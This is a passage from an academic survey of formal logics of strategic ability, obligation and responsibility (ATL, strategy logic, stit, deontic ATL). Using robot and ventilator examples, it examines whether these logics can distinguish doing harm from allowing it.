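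ATL comes close to expressing this. The formula ¬⟨⟨b⟩⟩X ¬covered is true at the starting state, and means that b cannot guarantee that a room stays empty. So for each of b's actions, a has an action that leaves no room empty. But suppose that each robot can also stay in the corridor. By staying there, b can guarantee that a room stays empty, so the formula is false. Yet b went to room 1, and a still had an action that would have left no room empty. No ATL formula at the starting state can be true when b goes to room 1 and false when b stays in the corridor, because its truth value does not depend on what b does. The strategy logic formula can, because y has a different value in the two cases.

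Stit can also make this comparison for a single step. The formula ¬[b cstit: X ¬covered] is true on the history where both robots go to room 1, because b's choice allows a history on which a goes to room 2. With more agents, the formula uses the group of everyone except a instead of b. Strategy logic extends the comparison to strategies over many steps.

Over many steps, however, it becomes harder to know what y is. Suppose that a enters a room first and b sees which one. The log again shows both robots in room 1. If b was going to room 1 in any case, a could have secured cover by choosing room 2. If b was following a, then a could not have secured it. Both strategies fit the log, so a reviewer has to know b's program, or have a good model of it. (Researchers have also defined degrees of responsibility on games like these, with probabilities added to the transitions.)

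Names for strategies solve a second problem. Ågotnes and Goranko, in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, point out that strategies in ATL are revocable. Professor Procrastinate illustrates why this matters. Suppose he has accepted the invitation and could write the review on any day. Then this formula is true:

⟨⟨professor⟩⟩G(¬written ∧ ⟨⟨professor⟩⟩X written)

He can leave the review unwritten forever and still be able, every day, to have it written by the next day, because the inner operator lets him drop the strategy he chose under the outer one. If strategies are irrevocable, the formula is false, because a strategy of never writing the review does not produce one tomorrow. In ATL with strategy contexts, which Guelev uses, an agent's strategy stays in force until the formula replaces it. *A Logic for Strategic Reasoning* (van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge,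 2005) extends ATL in another way, so that formulas can describe how one agent's choice of strategy affects the choices of others.

Both strategy logic and ATL with strategy contexts can express that a combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent would do better by changing its own strategy alone. The usual formulas assume one goal per agent. Guelev adds a comparison between goals. In one version, B₁ < B₂ is true if the agent prefers every path that satisfies B₂ to every path that satisfies B₁, which is close to Horty's way of comparing sets of histories. If the paths fall into finitely many grades, each of which an LTL formula can describe, formulas with the comparison can be translated into formulas without it. Existing algorithms can handle the result, though sometimes only with a lot of computation. Guelev uses the comparison for equilibria, not obligations,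 but a strategic ought also needs both strategies and a preference between sets of paths.

### What it costs to check a formula

The stit results in the second section were about satisfiability, meaning whether a formula is true in some model. Engineers more often have a particular model and ask whether a formula is true in it, which is called model checking.

Checking where an ATL formula is true is easy. To find the states where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G safe is true, a program starts with a list of all the safe states. It removes each state from which A has no combination of actions that keeps the next state on the list, whatever the others do, and repeats this until a round removes nothing. Every round but the last removes at least one state, so the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of states.

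| Logic | Model checking |
|---|---|
| ATL | P-complete |
| ATL with knowledge, agents with partial information and no memory | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| ATL\* | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Strategy logic, agents with memory | non-elementary |
| ATL, agents with partial information and perfect recall | undecidable |

P-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A polynomial-time solution helps only if the structure itself is small. The transition function needs an entry for every combination of actions, so ten robots with five actions each require 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, entries per state.

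ATL\* allows any LTL formula after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, such as "a visits both rooms again and again". In the worst case, model checking then takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Strategy logic is harder still. Galimullin and colleagues (2025) note that its model checking is non-elementary if agents have memory, which means that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time. The formula for the two rooms is not hard to check, since it has one quantifier and looks one step ahead. Checking takes so much time for long formulas in which "for some strategy" and "for every strategy" alternate.

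The problem in the last row of the table is the most serious for real agents, which rarely see the whole state. In plain ATL, the robot at the door with two buttons has a strategy for opening it, which is to press whichever button works, even though the robot cannot tell which one does. If we require a strategy to choose the same action wherever the agent has the same information, and to succeed from every state the agent cannot rule out, the robot no longer has a strategy for opening the door.

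A finite structure contains only finitely many such strategies when agents have no memory, so a program can search through them. There are infinitely many when agents remember everything they have observed, but for a single agent a program can still track the set of states the agent considers possible. This no longer works for a group whose members observe different things. Cătălin Dima and Ferucio Țiplea proved in 2011 that no algorithm can decide every case, by encoding the computations of a Turing machine in a game of this kind. Designers can still check particular systems or restrict the agents' memory. They can also let a learning algorithm search for a strategy, usually without any guarantee that it finds one if one exists.

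### Norms on states

The logics described so far do not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. Jamroga, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2004), in *Obligations vs. Abilities of Agents via Deontic ATL*, add a relation that links each state to the states that are ideal relative to it. The formula O φ, read "it is obligatory that φ", is true at a state if φ is true at all the states ideal relative to that state. They treat obligations as requirements on a system and ask which agents can meet them.

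In the two-rooms case, let the states in which both rooms are covered be the ideal ones. At the starting state the following is then true:

O covered ∧ ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩X covered ∧ ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩X covered ∧ ¬⟨⟨b⟩⟩X covered

So the two robots can meet the requirement together, but neither can do so alone. O can also apply to abilities. A hospital might require that the night nurse always be able to open the medicine cabinet, written O⟨⟨nurse⟩⟩X open. This differs from requiring that the cabinet be open.

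Jamroga and colleagues also propose an operator for "unconditional permission". Ordinary permission requires only that φ be true in at least one ideal state, whereas unconditional permission requires every state where φ is true to be ideal. This resembles Anderson's strong permission. If covering the rooms were unconditionally permitted, covering them and breaking a window would be too.

Because the norm attaches to states, the verdict does not depend on how the agents reached them. Robot a might cover the rooms by driving to room 2, or by ramming b until b ends up there. If both routes lead to the same state, the verdict is the same. The modeller can split that state in two and make only one of the new states ideal, but must then decide in advance which routes matter.

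### Norms on moves

A second approach attaches norms to transitions. A normative system, or social law, lists the actions each agent must not take at each state. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz used such laws in the 1990s to coordinate robots, and Wooldridge and van der Hoek combined them with ATL in *On obligations and normative ability* (2005). A group has the normative ability to bring about φ if it has a strategy that guarantees φ and complies with the norms. In a later version by van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, which Galimullin and colleagues (2026) describe, the modeller deletes every transition that involves a forbidden action. A group A can then bring about φ under the norms if ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true in the structure that remains.

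Suppose a norm forbids b from entering room 1. Once we delete the forbidden transitions, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X covered is true, because a can go to room 1 and rely on b to go to room 2. The prohibition on one agent has given the other an ability, but only if b complies. If we require compliance only from a, a still cannot guarantee coverage.

Knobbout and Dastani (2012), in *Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems*, separate assumptions about a group's compliance from assumptions about everyone else's. Their logic keeps the forbidden transitions in the structure, and each statement that a group can guarantee φ specifies how far the group complies and how far the others do. The statement is true if the group has a strategy that complies to the degree stated for it and guarantees φ on every path where the others comply to the degree stated for them.

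Knobbout and Dastani apply this to two trains at opposite ends of a tunnel with room for only one. Each train can wait or go. If both go, they crash, and if one goes while the other waits, both get through in the end. One norm is addressed to the pair and forbids them to go at the same time, and another is addressed to train 2 and forbids it to wait while train 1 has yet to pass through. If train 2 obeys its own norm, train 1 can guarantee that both get through by waiting first. Train 2 cannot guarantee this even if it obeys, because train 1 may go at the same time. Train 2 can only be sure that the pair respects the joint norm by waiting, which its own norm forbids. They call norms "self-supporting" if individual agents control whether they violate them.

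Deleting transitions keeps the reasoning simple but removes every violation from the model. If the norm forbids b from entering room 1 and b enters it anyway, the resulting state may no longer be reachable in the structure, and then we cannot ask what the robots should do next. Such a logic therefore has no contrary-to-duty obligations unless the modeller also keeps the original structure.

Fines avoid this. Galimullin and colleagues (2025) distinguish "regimenting" norms, which turn a forbidden move into one that changes nothing, from "sanctioning" norms, which allow the move but attach a penalty. To add a sanction, they copy the state where the agents make the forbidden move, label the copy "fine", and redirect the move to it. From the copy, moves without a fine lead to the same states as before. Although the penalty is attached to a state, agents can reach that state only by making the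 forbidden move.

Their example is a norm that fines two agents whenever they choose different actions. Neither agent has a strategy that guarantees it will avoid the fine, since the other may always choose differently. Our two robots would be in the same position if they were fined for leaving a room empty. The label "fine" also does not record who was at fault, and in the robots' case there may be no answer, since each robot's move was wrong only in combination with the other's.

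### Norms on strategies

Broersen (2006), in *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL*, defines obligations in terms of strategies that avoid a penalty. O_A(ρ ≤ δ : ξ) means that if the agents in A reach δ, they must have achieved ρ by then or incur the bad condition ξ. The paper's example is a Dutch traffic rule that a driver must signal (ρ) before turning off (δ) or become liable to a fine (ξ).

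The obligation is true at a state if A has no strategy that guarantees all of the following: A reaches δ, ρ is false up to and including the first state where δ is true, and ξ is false at that state. In ATL, with "until" as defined in the first section, this is

¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩((¬ρ ∧ ¬δ) U (δ ∧ ¬ρ ∧ ¬ξ))

(Broersen's own formula treats the present state separately and contains a slip. It makes the obligation true when the driver is already turning without having signalled and is not liable to anything, which the truth condition rules out.)

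Since the result is an ordinary ATL formula, existing model checkers can evaluate it. The obligation also includes a deadline, which the borrower's open-ended duty to repay the loan lacked. (Broersen points out that an agent can breach some duties even without a deadline, for instance by burning a library book that one has to return some day.)

A driver's duties depend on what ξ stands for. If it meant "receives a fine" instead of "is liable to a fine", a driver who knew of a junction without police would have a strategy for turning there without signalling or being fined, and so would have no duty to signal.

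The definition can also give the wrong result when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the driver wants to turn across oncoming traffic that might never clear. No strategy guarantees that the car turns, so none guarantees that it turns without signalling and without liability, and the definition implies that the driver ought to signal. But by the same reasoning, the driver ought to sound the horn, or sing, before turning. To avoid this, Broersen defines a "deliberate" obligation, which also requires that A have a strategy for reaching δ without ρ. This removes the duty to sing, but it also removes the duty to signal, because a driver who cannot guarantee the turn cannot guarantee an unsignalled turn either. Requiring a guarantee is too demanding here, as it was for dominance when the care robot's patient might die in any case.

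Broersen applies deliberate obligations to Chisholm's four sentences about the man who ought to help his neighbours. Unlike the version with successive ⊙ obligations, this one keeps the natural order, in which he tells them before he goes. Each duty has its own penalty:

1. He must help before it is too late, or ξ.
2. He must tell them before he helps, or ζ.
3. If he is not going to help, he must refrain from telling them until it is too late, or η.
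4. He is not going to help before it is too late.

The first two formulas imply that he must tell his neighbours before it is too late, or face ξ or ζ. The last two imply that he must not tell them, or face η. These duties conflict, but the formulas are consistent, because they imply only that he cannot avoid every penalty. Since he is not going to help, ξ is certain anyway, and telling them would gain him nothing. He can still avoid η, so he should not tell them.

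This gives the answer most people expect, but Broersen can state the fourth sentence in ATL only by saying that the man does not help in time on any path, which means that he cannot. Broersen concedes that this is awkward and would prefer to model it as an intention. The actualist treatment of Professor Procrastinate likewise enters a predictable failure into the model as a fact.

In Broersen's logic, the norm divides strategies into good and bad according to penalties, but the logic does not rank the penalties. If the man could still have avoided ξ, he would have had to weigh it against η, and Broersen leaves the order of preference between bad conditions outside the logic.

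### Rules that change during play

All these norms are fixed before the game starts. Several recent logics let the rules or the available actions change, and express those changes in their formulas. LAMB, a 2025 logic by Galimullin and colleagues, has formulas that can describe what would be true after someone changes a label, redirects a transition or adds a state. A designer can then check whether a norm would have the desired effect before introducing it. Model checking for LAMB is P-complete, as it is for ATL. Finding a suitable change is harder, since deciding whether some change of limited size would make a given formula true is NP-complete.

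In Galimullin and colleagues (2026), a designer grants and revokes actions instead. Two robots have to carry an oxygen tank to Bob, who has a respiratory disorder. They start in the salon of a circular flat with three areas, and the tank moves only if both robots go in the same direction. Robot 1 can go left or right, but robot 2 can only go left, which takes the tank across a warm balcony before it reaches Bob, and the tank should not get warm. If the designer grants robot 2 the action "right", the robots can reach Bob in one step. If the designer then revokes robot 1's action "left" wherever the tank has not yet reached Bob, the robots cannot take the tank to the balcony first.

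Both changes are necessary. If the designer revoked only "left" from robot 1, robot 1 could only go right and robot 2 could only go left. The tank would stay in the salon, safe from the heat. This would fully satisfy the prohibition, but Bob would get no oxygen.

This logic also requires every agent to keep at least one action, so if a revocation would remove all of an agent's actions at a state, the agent keeps them all. A ban on robot 2 going left therefore has no effect until the designer grants it the action "right". It would be more natural to say that robot 2 breaks the rule whatever it does, but the logic cannot express such a dilemma because it represents forbidden actions as missing ones.

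In both logics the designer changes the structure from outside. In *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann 2026), players make the changes as moves in the game. The "demon" removes transitions, the "angel" adds them, and the "traveller" moves along those that exist. Each change has a cost, and a player can spend only a limited amount per step. In the paper's example, the demon is a security engineer and the traveller is a user of a computer system. The engineer can permanently keep the user out of the administrative module by spending at most 2 per step, if the user is not already in it.

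These games are computationally harder to analyse. Model checking is PSPACE-complete if only one kind of change is possible, and the known upper bound for the full logic with both players is exponential space.

The angel and the demon have different kinds of control over the traveller. When a user mistypes a password and gets stuck in an error state, the angel can add a transition back to the login page. The user can then leave, but may stay. The engineer, by contrast, can guarantee that the user never reaches the administrative module. If the engineer does nothing, the user may or may not reach it.

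## Whether choice operators can tell doing from allowing

The operators described so far express what agents guarantee, what they could have guaranteed instead, and what they ought to guarantee. Most people also think it matters whether an agent does harm or merely allows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out that if it did not matter, active euthanasia would be acceptable wherever passive euthanasia is, and nobody could object to bombing innocent civilians if this reduced total deaths in a war.

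Philosophers disagree about whether the distinction has this importance. James Rachels argued in 1975 that it has none, giving the example of two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones comes to do the same, finds his cousin already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels thinks Jones behaves as badly as Smith. Warren Quinn replied that the distinction affects how much it takes to justify an act, so an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die may still be equally bad. A logic does not have to settle this dispute, but both sides need to be able to state it, which requires a formula that is true when an agent does harm and false when the agent merely allows it.

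### The ventilator pair

A patient cannot breathe without a ventilator, which a nurse connected earlier. A care robot is alone with the patient and can reach the power switch.

- **Switching off:** The ventilator is running. The robot presses the switch, the ventilator stops and the patient dies.
- **Not switching on:** The ventilator has stopped because of a fault, and pressing the switch would restart it. The robot leaves the switch alone and the patient dies.

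In both cases the robot could have kept the patient alive without sacrificing anything. Most people would say it kills the patient by switching off, and lets the patient die by not switching on.

Some philosophers would dispute the first of these verdicts, because the robot only removes something that was preventing death. Philippa Foot calls this "enabling" and counts it as a way of allowing harm, while Quinn and Jonathan Bennett count it as doing harm. Jeff McMahan counts withdrawing protection as allowing harm only if the agent who withdraws it also provided it, and if it either needs more from that agent or is not yet working. By this criterion, a doctor who unplugs their own patient to save five others may merely let that patient die, but the robot kills, since the nurse provided the ventilator. A reader who sides with Foot can use a different pair of cases, in which the robot injects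 a lethal drug in one and withholds an antidote in the other. The argument below works equally well for that pair.

### The candidate definitions

Lorini, Longin and Mayor (2014), in *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution*, used a stit logic with knowledge to study how people attribute responsibility and feel guilt or pride as a result. Later work credits them with distinguishing active from passive responsibility. An agent α is actively responsible for A if its choice guaranteed A and A was not already settled, which is the condition for [α dstit: A]. It is passively responsible if A came about and it had a choice that would have prevented A.

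Several works describe the distinction between active and passive responsibility in terms of doing and allowing. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) explains active responsibility as making something happen and passive responsibility as merely letting it happen. A table in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) labels the active forms "contributions" and the passive forms "omissions".

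Naumov and Tao (2023), in *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games*, define a similar pair. If agents have full information about their situation, "seeing-to-it responsibility" is the same as active responsibility. An agent is "counterfactually responsible" for A if A is true and the agent had an action that would have prevented A whatever the others did:

A ∧ ◇[α cstit: ¬A]

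Counterfactual responsibility is stricter than passive responsibility, which Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) define in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* by holding the other agents' actions fixed. Streit's *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT* adapts an example from Sergot to show the difference. Alice carries a vase outside, Bob does not, and rain ruins it. Given what Bob did, Alice could have saved the vase by leaving it indoors, so she is passively responsible. She is not counterfactually responsible, because if she had left it indoors, Bob might have carried it out. The two definitions agree about the robot with the ventilator because it is the only agent with a choice.

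Refraining might look like a further candidate, but Naumov and Tao prove that it is already part of counterfactual responsibility. An agent is counterfactually responsible for A if and only if A is true and the agent refrains from seeing to it that A is false:

A ∧ [α dstit: ¬[α dstit: ¬A]]

So counterfactual responsibility can be defined from seeing-to-it. Naumov and Tao compare two games to show that seeing-to-it cannot be defined from counterfactual responsibility. In both games, Alice has three actions: a guarantees p, c leaves p to chance, and b works like a in one game and like c in the other. Suppose Alice takes b and p comes true. She saw to it that p only in the game where b works like a, yet every formula built from counterfactual responsibility and knowledge has the same truth value in both games.

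Bentzen defines an operator for allowing, written ¬[α cstit: ¬A], on which an agent allows A if A is true on at least one history in the agent's choice. Someone who rolls a die and gets a two allowed it to show a two. But on this definition everyone also allows everything that happens, including events beyond the visible universe. People even allow things that do not happen, if their choice left them possible. Bentzen thinks this is less absurd than it sounds, since courts punish drunk drivers who hurt nobody. Still, agents have too little control over what they allow in this sense to be responsible for all of it. Bentzen therefore also requires for responsibility that the agent could have prevented the outcome, which leads back to Naumov and Tao's formula for counterfactual responsibility.

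Bentzen's operator also cannot express *merely* allowing. Whatever an agent sees to is true on every history in its choice, so under this operator the agent allows it too.

### One tree for both cases

The simplest model of either ventilator case has one moment, m, and two histories, e₁ and e₂. The patient dies on e₁ and lives on e₂. The robot has two choices, {e₁} and {e₂}.

| | {e₁}: the patient dies | {e₂}: the patient lives |
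|---|---|---|
| Switching off | press the switch | leave it alone |
| Not switching on | leave it alone | press the switch |

The words in the cells are only for the reader. Choices in a stit model have no names, so the two rows describe the same model. All the candidate definitions therefore give the same verdict on both cases:

| Notion | Formula | Switching off | Not switching on |
|---|---|---|---|
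| Active responsibility | [robot dstit: the patient dies] | true | true |
| Passive responsibility | the patient dies ∧ ◇[robot cstit: the patient lives] | true | true |
| Refraining from saving | [robot dstit: ¬[robot dstit: the patient lives]] | true | true |
| Bentzen's allowing | ¬[robot cstit: the patient lives] | true | true |

A cleverer formula would not help, for the following reason:

1. Whether a stit formula is true at a moment and history depends only on the tree, on how the agents' choices divide the histories, and on which basic statements are true where.
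2. Switching off and not switching on can have the same tree and the same choices, with the same labels "dead" and "alive".
3. So every stit formula over those labels has the same truth value in both cases.
4. The robot does harm by switching off and merely allows it by not switching on.
5. So no stit formula over those labels is true whenever an agent does harm and false whenever an agent merely allows it.

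Premise 1 follows from the definitions of the operators, by the same kind of induction that showed LTL cannot distinguish two trees that share a history. It remains true if we add operators for groups or strategies. Premise 4 is the moral judgment that Foot would reject for the ventilator but accept for the lethal drug and the antidote.

The second premise is the most open to attack, since a critic could say that a model without the switch leaves out what matters. But stit models normally leave such things out, and Streit considers this focus on outcomes a good basis for a minimal logic of responsibility. Naumov and Tao's games have named actions, but "abstaining" is an action with the same status as "shoot", and the formulas of their logic cannot mention the names.

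A modeller could add the label "the robot presses the switch". The formula "the robot presses the switch and the patient dies" is then true only in the case of switching off. But the label separates moving from keeping still, which is not the same as separating doing from allowing. In an example of Foot's, an actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance and doesn't merely allow it to be spoiled. In one of Bennett's, a would-be donor lets a starving child die by phoning an attorney to cancel a payment. The modeller could instead add the label "the robot does harm", but would then have to classify each case as doing or allowing before using the logic.

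Adding intentions to the models does not separate the cases either. Bentzen gives each choice a non-empty set of intended histories. Each of the robot's choices contains only one history, so the robot must intend that history, and the two models are still identical. Richer models of intention would not help much, because doing harm is different from intending it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a driver can kill a pedestrian without meaning to, and someone can deliberately let a child drown to inherit a fortune.

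Streit's own proposal adds probabilities, so that an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had an option that would have made the outcome less likely. This helps when, for example, two people each fire one bullet at a victim, and one bullet might kill but two certainly will. Neither shooter guaranteed the death or could have guaranteed survival, but each could have made the death less likely by loading a blank. In the ventilator cases, though, the robot's choice raises the probability of death from 0 to 1 whether it switches the ventilator off or fails to switch it on.

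### Where active and passive responsibility divide cases

The same-tree argument does not rule out that active responsibility coincides with doing harm in most other cases. Two simple examples show that active responsibility can give the opposite result.

An assassin can shoot at a politician or hold fire, and the shot may hit or miss. On the history where it hits, the politician dies, but choosing to shoot did not guarantee the death, because that choice also contains the history where the shot misses. The assassin is therefore not actively responsible for the death, but is passively responsible, because holding fire would have prevented it.

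Suppose a swimmer is drowning in a pool with one bystander nearby. The swimmer will live if the bystander throws a rope and will certainly drown otherwise. The bystander does nothing. This choice guaranteed a death that was not already settled, so the bystander is actively responsible for it. The bystander is also passively responsible, because throwing the rope would have prevented the death.

| | Ordinary description | Actively responsible | Passively responsible |
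|---|---|---|---|
| Assassin whose shot hits | kills | no | yes |
| Bystander at a certain drowning | lets die | yes | yes |

If being passively but not actively responsible for something meant letting it happen, the assassin would have let the politician die, and the bystander would have killed the swimmer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that guaranteeing an outcome is morally different from making it merely possible or probable, but that this is not the difference between doing and allowing. A poisoner kills even if there was a 20% chance that the poison would not work. And the only person able to water a plant can guarantee its death by leaving it dry.

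De Giacomo and colleagues also use the example of a robot that decides each morning and afternoon whether to water a plant, knowing that it may rain. The robot never waters it, no rain falls and the plant dies. The robot is passively responsible, because it could have watered the plant, but not actively responsible, because rain might have saved it. If the plant is indoors, the same inaction guarantees that it dies, so the robot is actively responsible. Yet the robot lets the plant die in both cases, and its category changes only because of whether rain could have saved the plant.

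De Giacomo and colleagues also define a stronger form of passive responsibility, which they call "inexcusable". An agent is inexcusably responsible only if the alternative that would have prevented the outcome was no worse at avoiding it than the one the agent chose, whatever the environment did. This excludes agents who took the safer option and had bad luck. The assassin and the bystander are both inexcusably responsible, because holding fire and throwing the rope would each have prevented the death for certain.

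Some clear cases of doing harm involve neither kind of responsibility. In an example from Parker and colleagues, three men push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. No single man's pushing guaranteed that the car would fall, and no single man could have prevented it by stopping. Parker and colleagues therefore add "contributive" responsibility, which a man has if he belongs to a group whose actions guaranteed the outcome and would not have done so without his. Each of the three men has it, because any two of them form such a group. But the bystander at the pool has it too, as a group of one, so contributive responsibility does not separate doing from allowing either.

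An agent's ignorance can have the same effect as the number of agents. Naumov and Tao consider a firing squad in which at least one rifle contains a blank, and no member knows whose. When an agent cannot tell which situation it is in, their definitions require either that its action guarantee the outcome in every situation it cannot rule out, or that a single action would have prevented the outcome in all of them. No member of the squad meets either requirement, although the squad kills the prisoner.

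A defender of active responsibility could reply that the assassin does guarantee that a bullet flies towards the politician. We could then count an agent as doing harm if it is actively responsible for some event that leads to the harm. But the bystander would also count as doing harm, because he guarantees that no rope reaches the swimmer, who drowns for lack of one. To count the bullet and exclude the missing rope, we would need to know how each is connected to the death, which the tree does not show.

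### Counting what else the agent could have done

Another objection to premise 2 is that two choices are too few. A robot beside a ventilator can move its arm in many ways, only a few of which press the switch. Bennett's theory of doing and allowing relies on this fact. An agent's conduct is positively relevant to an outcome if most of the ways the agent could have behaved would not have led to that outcome, and negatively relevant otherwise. Bennett intends this to be the distinction behind our talk of killing and letting die, though he admits the match may be inexact.

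Suppose that the robot has 100 possible movements, including keeping still, and exactly one of them presses the switch.

| | Movements after which the patient dies | Movements after which the patient lives | Relevance to the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 1 | 99 | positive |
| Not switching on | 99 | 1 | negative |

Bennett's account classifies both cases correctly, and the two trees now differ. But stit formulas over "dead" and "alive" still cannot distinguish the trees, because ninety-nine choices that guarantee death have the same effect on a formula's truth as one. We can match each history in one tree with every history in the other that has the same label. Each history has at least one match, and each choice contains a single history. So every history or choice that an operator quantifies over in one tree has a match in the other, and by induction every formula has the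 same truth value at matching histories.

To use Bennett's account, then, a modeller has to add an operator such as "most of α's choices guarantee A", or give each movement a separate label and write a very long formula that does the same job. The modeller also has to decide what counts as one alternative. Suppose the modeller distinguishes 300 ways of pressing the switch, by finger, speed and force, but leaves the other 99 movements as they were. In the case of switching off, 300 of the 399 alternatives now lead to death, so the robot's conduct becomes negative. In the case of not switching on, only 99 do, so its conduct becomes positive. Both verdicts have reversed, although nothing about the robot or the patient has changed.

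A critic could say that the modeller should describe all movements in equal detail. That seems right, but the tree supplies no standard of equal detail. For example, a robot's controller might accept only two commands, "press" and "wait". If we count commands, exactly half the alternatives lead to death in each case. Because half is not most, Bennett's definition makes the robot's conduct negative in both cases, so switching off counts as letting the patient die.

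Even with an agreed way of counting, Bennett's account faces well-known counterexamples. Quinn describes two cases in which Henry's movements determine whether Bill lives:

- If Henry keeps perfectly still, dust will settle on a tiny electric circuit and close it, which will set off an explosion and kill Bill. Any movement will prevent this. Henry keeps still.
- If Henry moves at all, a motion detector will set off an explosion and kill Bill. Henry waves an arm.

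Bennett has to classify Henry's keeping still as positive, because nearly all of Henry's alternatives would have saved Bill from the dust, yet Henry seems merely to let Bill die. In the motion detector case, Henry seems to kill Bill by waving, but nearly any movement he could have made would have triggered the detector, so Bennett has to classify the wave as negative.

Bennett replies that these intuitions are unreliable. Keeping still is rarely the only way to bring something about, so people assume that anyone who keeps still is merely allowing things to happen. He offers a counterexample in which an agent finds himself sitting on a patient's chest. Any movement would let the patient breathe, but the agent keeps still and the patient suffocates. Many people would call this killing. The example shows that an agent can do harm without moving, but it does not explain why the wave of the arm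 should count as letting Bill die.

Frances Howard-Snyder's counterexample is harder to answer. Sassan, an assassin, is about to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching and will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan could save Victor only by turning the gun on Baxter, but instead shoots Victor, who dies instantly. Most of the ways Sassan could have behaved would have led to Victor's death, so on Bennett's account Sassan's conduct is negatively relevant to it. Yet Sassan plainly killed Victor. Bennett suggests describing the outcome as Victor's death at a particular time. If Sassan had hesitated, Victor would have died slightly later, so most alternatives would not have led to a death at that time. Howard-Snyder replies that we can give Baxter a faster gun, so that Victor would have died at the same time either way.

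A smaller addition to the tree also separates the ventilator cases. Alan Donagan asks what would have happened if the agent had not exercised its agency at all, for instance because it was asleep or in a trance. If the outcome would have happened anyway, the agent allowed it; otherwise, the agent did it. A modeller could represent this test by marking one choice at each moment as the default. If the robot switches the ventilator off, it does harm, because the patient would have lived had it done nothing. If it fails to switch the ventilator on, it allows harm, because the patient dies when the robot does nothing. The default does not depend on how many other choices there are, so the counting problem does not arise.

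Bennett objects to Donagan's account with a case in which Henry feels a spasm coming that would jerk his hand onto an alarm button. Henry suppresses the spasm and the alarm stays silent. On Donagan's account he keeps the alarm silent, but he seems only to refrain from setting it off. The account also fails for Sassan, because Baxter would have shot Victor if Sassan had been in a trance.

The stit operators classify Sassan as actively responsible, as long as the shot was certain to kill and Sassan could have stopped Baxter. If Sassan could not have stopped Baxter, Victor's death was settled, and the operators classify Sassan as neither actively nor passively responsible for it, even though the bullet that killed Victor came from Sassan's gun.

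## Adding causes to the models of choice

Sassan's shot at Victor is a case of preemption, in which one cause produces a harm before a second one can. Two other kinds of case are just as hard. In over-determination, several causes act together although fewer would have been enough. In an omission, someone who could have prevented the harm does nothing. A logic that separated doing harm from allowing it would count Sassan, but not Baxter, as doing harm. It would also count everyone whose bullet was enough to kill in a case of over-determination, but no mere bystander in a case of omission. To draw these distinctions, several logicians have added causal information to the tree of moments.

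### The but-for and NESS tests

Under the but-for test, which courts commonly use, an action is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it, all else held fixed. The test fails in cases of over-determination. If Alice and Carl each fire a fatal shot at Dan, he would still have died if only one of them had fired, so under the test neither shot is a cause of his death.

The legal scholar Richard Wright defended a more flexible test, known as NESS. Under this test, an action is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Alice's shot and Carl's shot were each sufficient alone, so each forms such a set by itself, and both are causes.

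Sergot states a version of this test using only choices. A group G passes if the choices of all the agents together guaranteed the outcome, but the choices of the agents outside G did not. Suppose a bomb detonates if an officer and one of that officer's technicians both press their buttons. Officer a has technicians c and d, officer b has only c, and a, b and c press.

- The smallest groups that guaranteed the explosion are {a, c} and {b, c}.
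- The smallest groups that pass the NESS test are {c} and {a, b}, because the others' choices would not have guaranteed the explosion without c, or without both officers.

The first two groups together contain a, b and c, and so do the second two. Sergot proves that the two methods yield the same contributors whenever everyone's choices together guaranteed the outcome and it was not already settled. If a, b and d press instead, b is not a contributor, because b's only technician did nothing.

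This version of NESS allows omissions to count as causes. In Sergot's analysis of the 2016 Brexit referendum, the contributors to the result are the people who voted to leave and those who abstained. The abstainers could have voted to remain, so the leave votes guaranteed a majority only in combination with the abstentions.

If the outcome depends partly on chance, the agents' choices together may not guarantee it, in which case no group passes the test. For these cases, Sergot asks whether the group could have ensured a different outcome, given what everyone else chose. This extends passive responsibility to groups. Suppose eight members of a firing squad shoot, and each shot might have been fatal but was not certain to be. Only all eight together could have ensured that the prisoner lived, so all eight are contributors.

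Streit explains how these definitions are related by asking, as before, whether the agent had an option that would have made the outcome less likely. We can compare the options with the other agents' choices held fixed or left open. If we also require one of the two probabilities to be 1 or 0, we get four definitions without probabilities:

| | Others' choices left open | Others' choices held fixed |
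|---|---|---|
| The outcome was certain, and the agent could have left it in doubt | active responsibility | Sergot's version of NESS |
| The outcome came about, and the agent could have ruled it out | counterfactual responsibility | passive responsibility |

Streit believes the definition in the top right cell is new, but it is equivalent to Sergot's condition. If the others' choices leave open a history without the outcome, then the choices everyone makes on that history do not guarantee the outcome, and the converse holds.

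Streit argues that counterexamples cannot show which column is correct, because each column suits different situations. For instance, holding the others' choices fixed makes more sense if the agent knew what they would do. None of the four definitions covers an agent who could have cut the risk of a death to 10% but left it at 50%, although this choice made the death much more likely.

None of these definitions solves the problem of the onlooker who may scream if a person jumps from a building. In another version of Sergot's story, a scream always startles the person into jumping. The model is the same for both versions, but in this one the scream causes the death. Sergot suggests holding fixed only those choices that do not causally depend on the group's own choice. That might give the right verdicts, but the modeller would have to add information about which choices causally depend on which.

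### Actions that oppose each other

Alexandru Baltag, Canavotto and Sonja Smets add a limited form of this information. In their main example, Alice shoots Dan dead. Beth, a bystander, could have stopped her by hitting her arm but is petrified with fear. Because Beth could have prevented the death, Alice's choice did not guarantee it, so [Alice dstit: Dan dies] is false even though Alice killed him.

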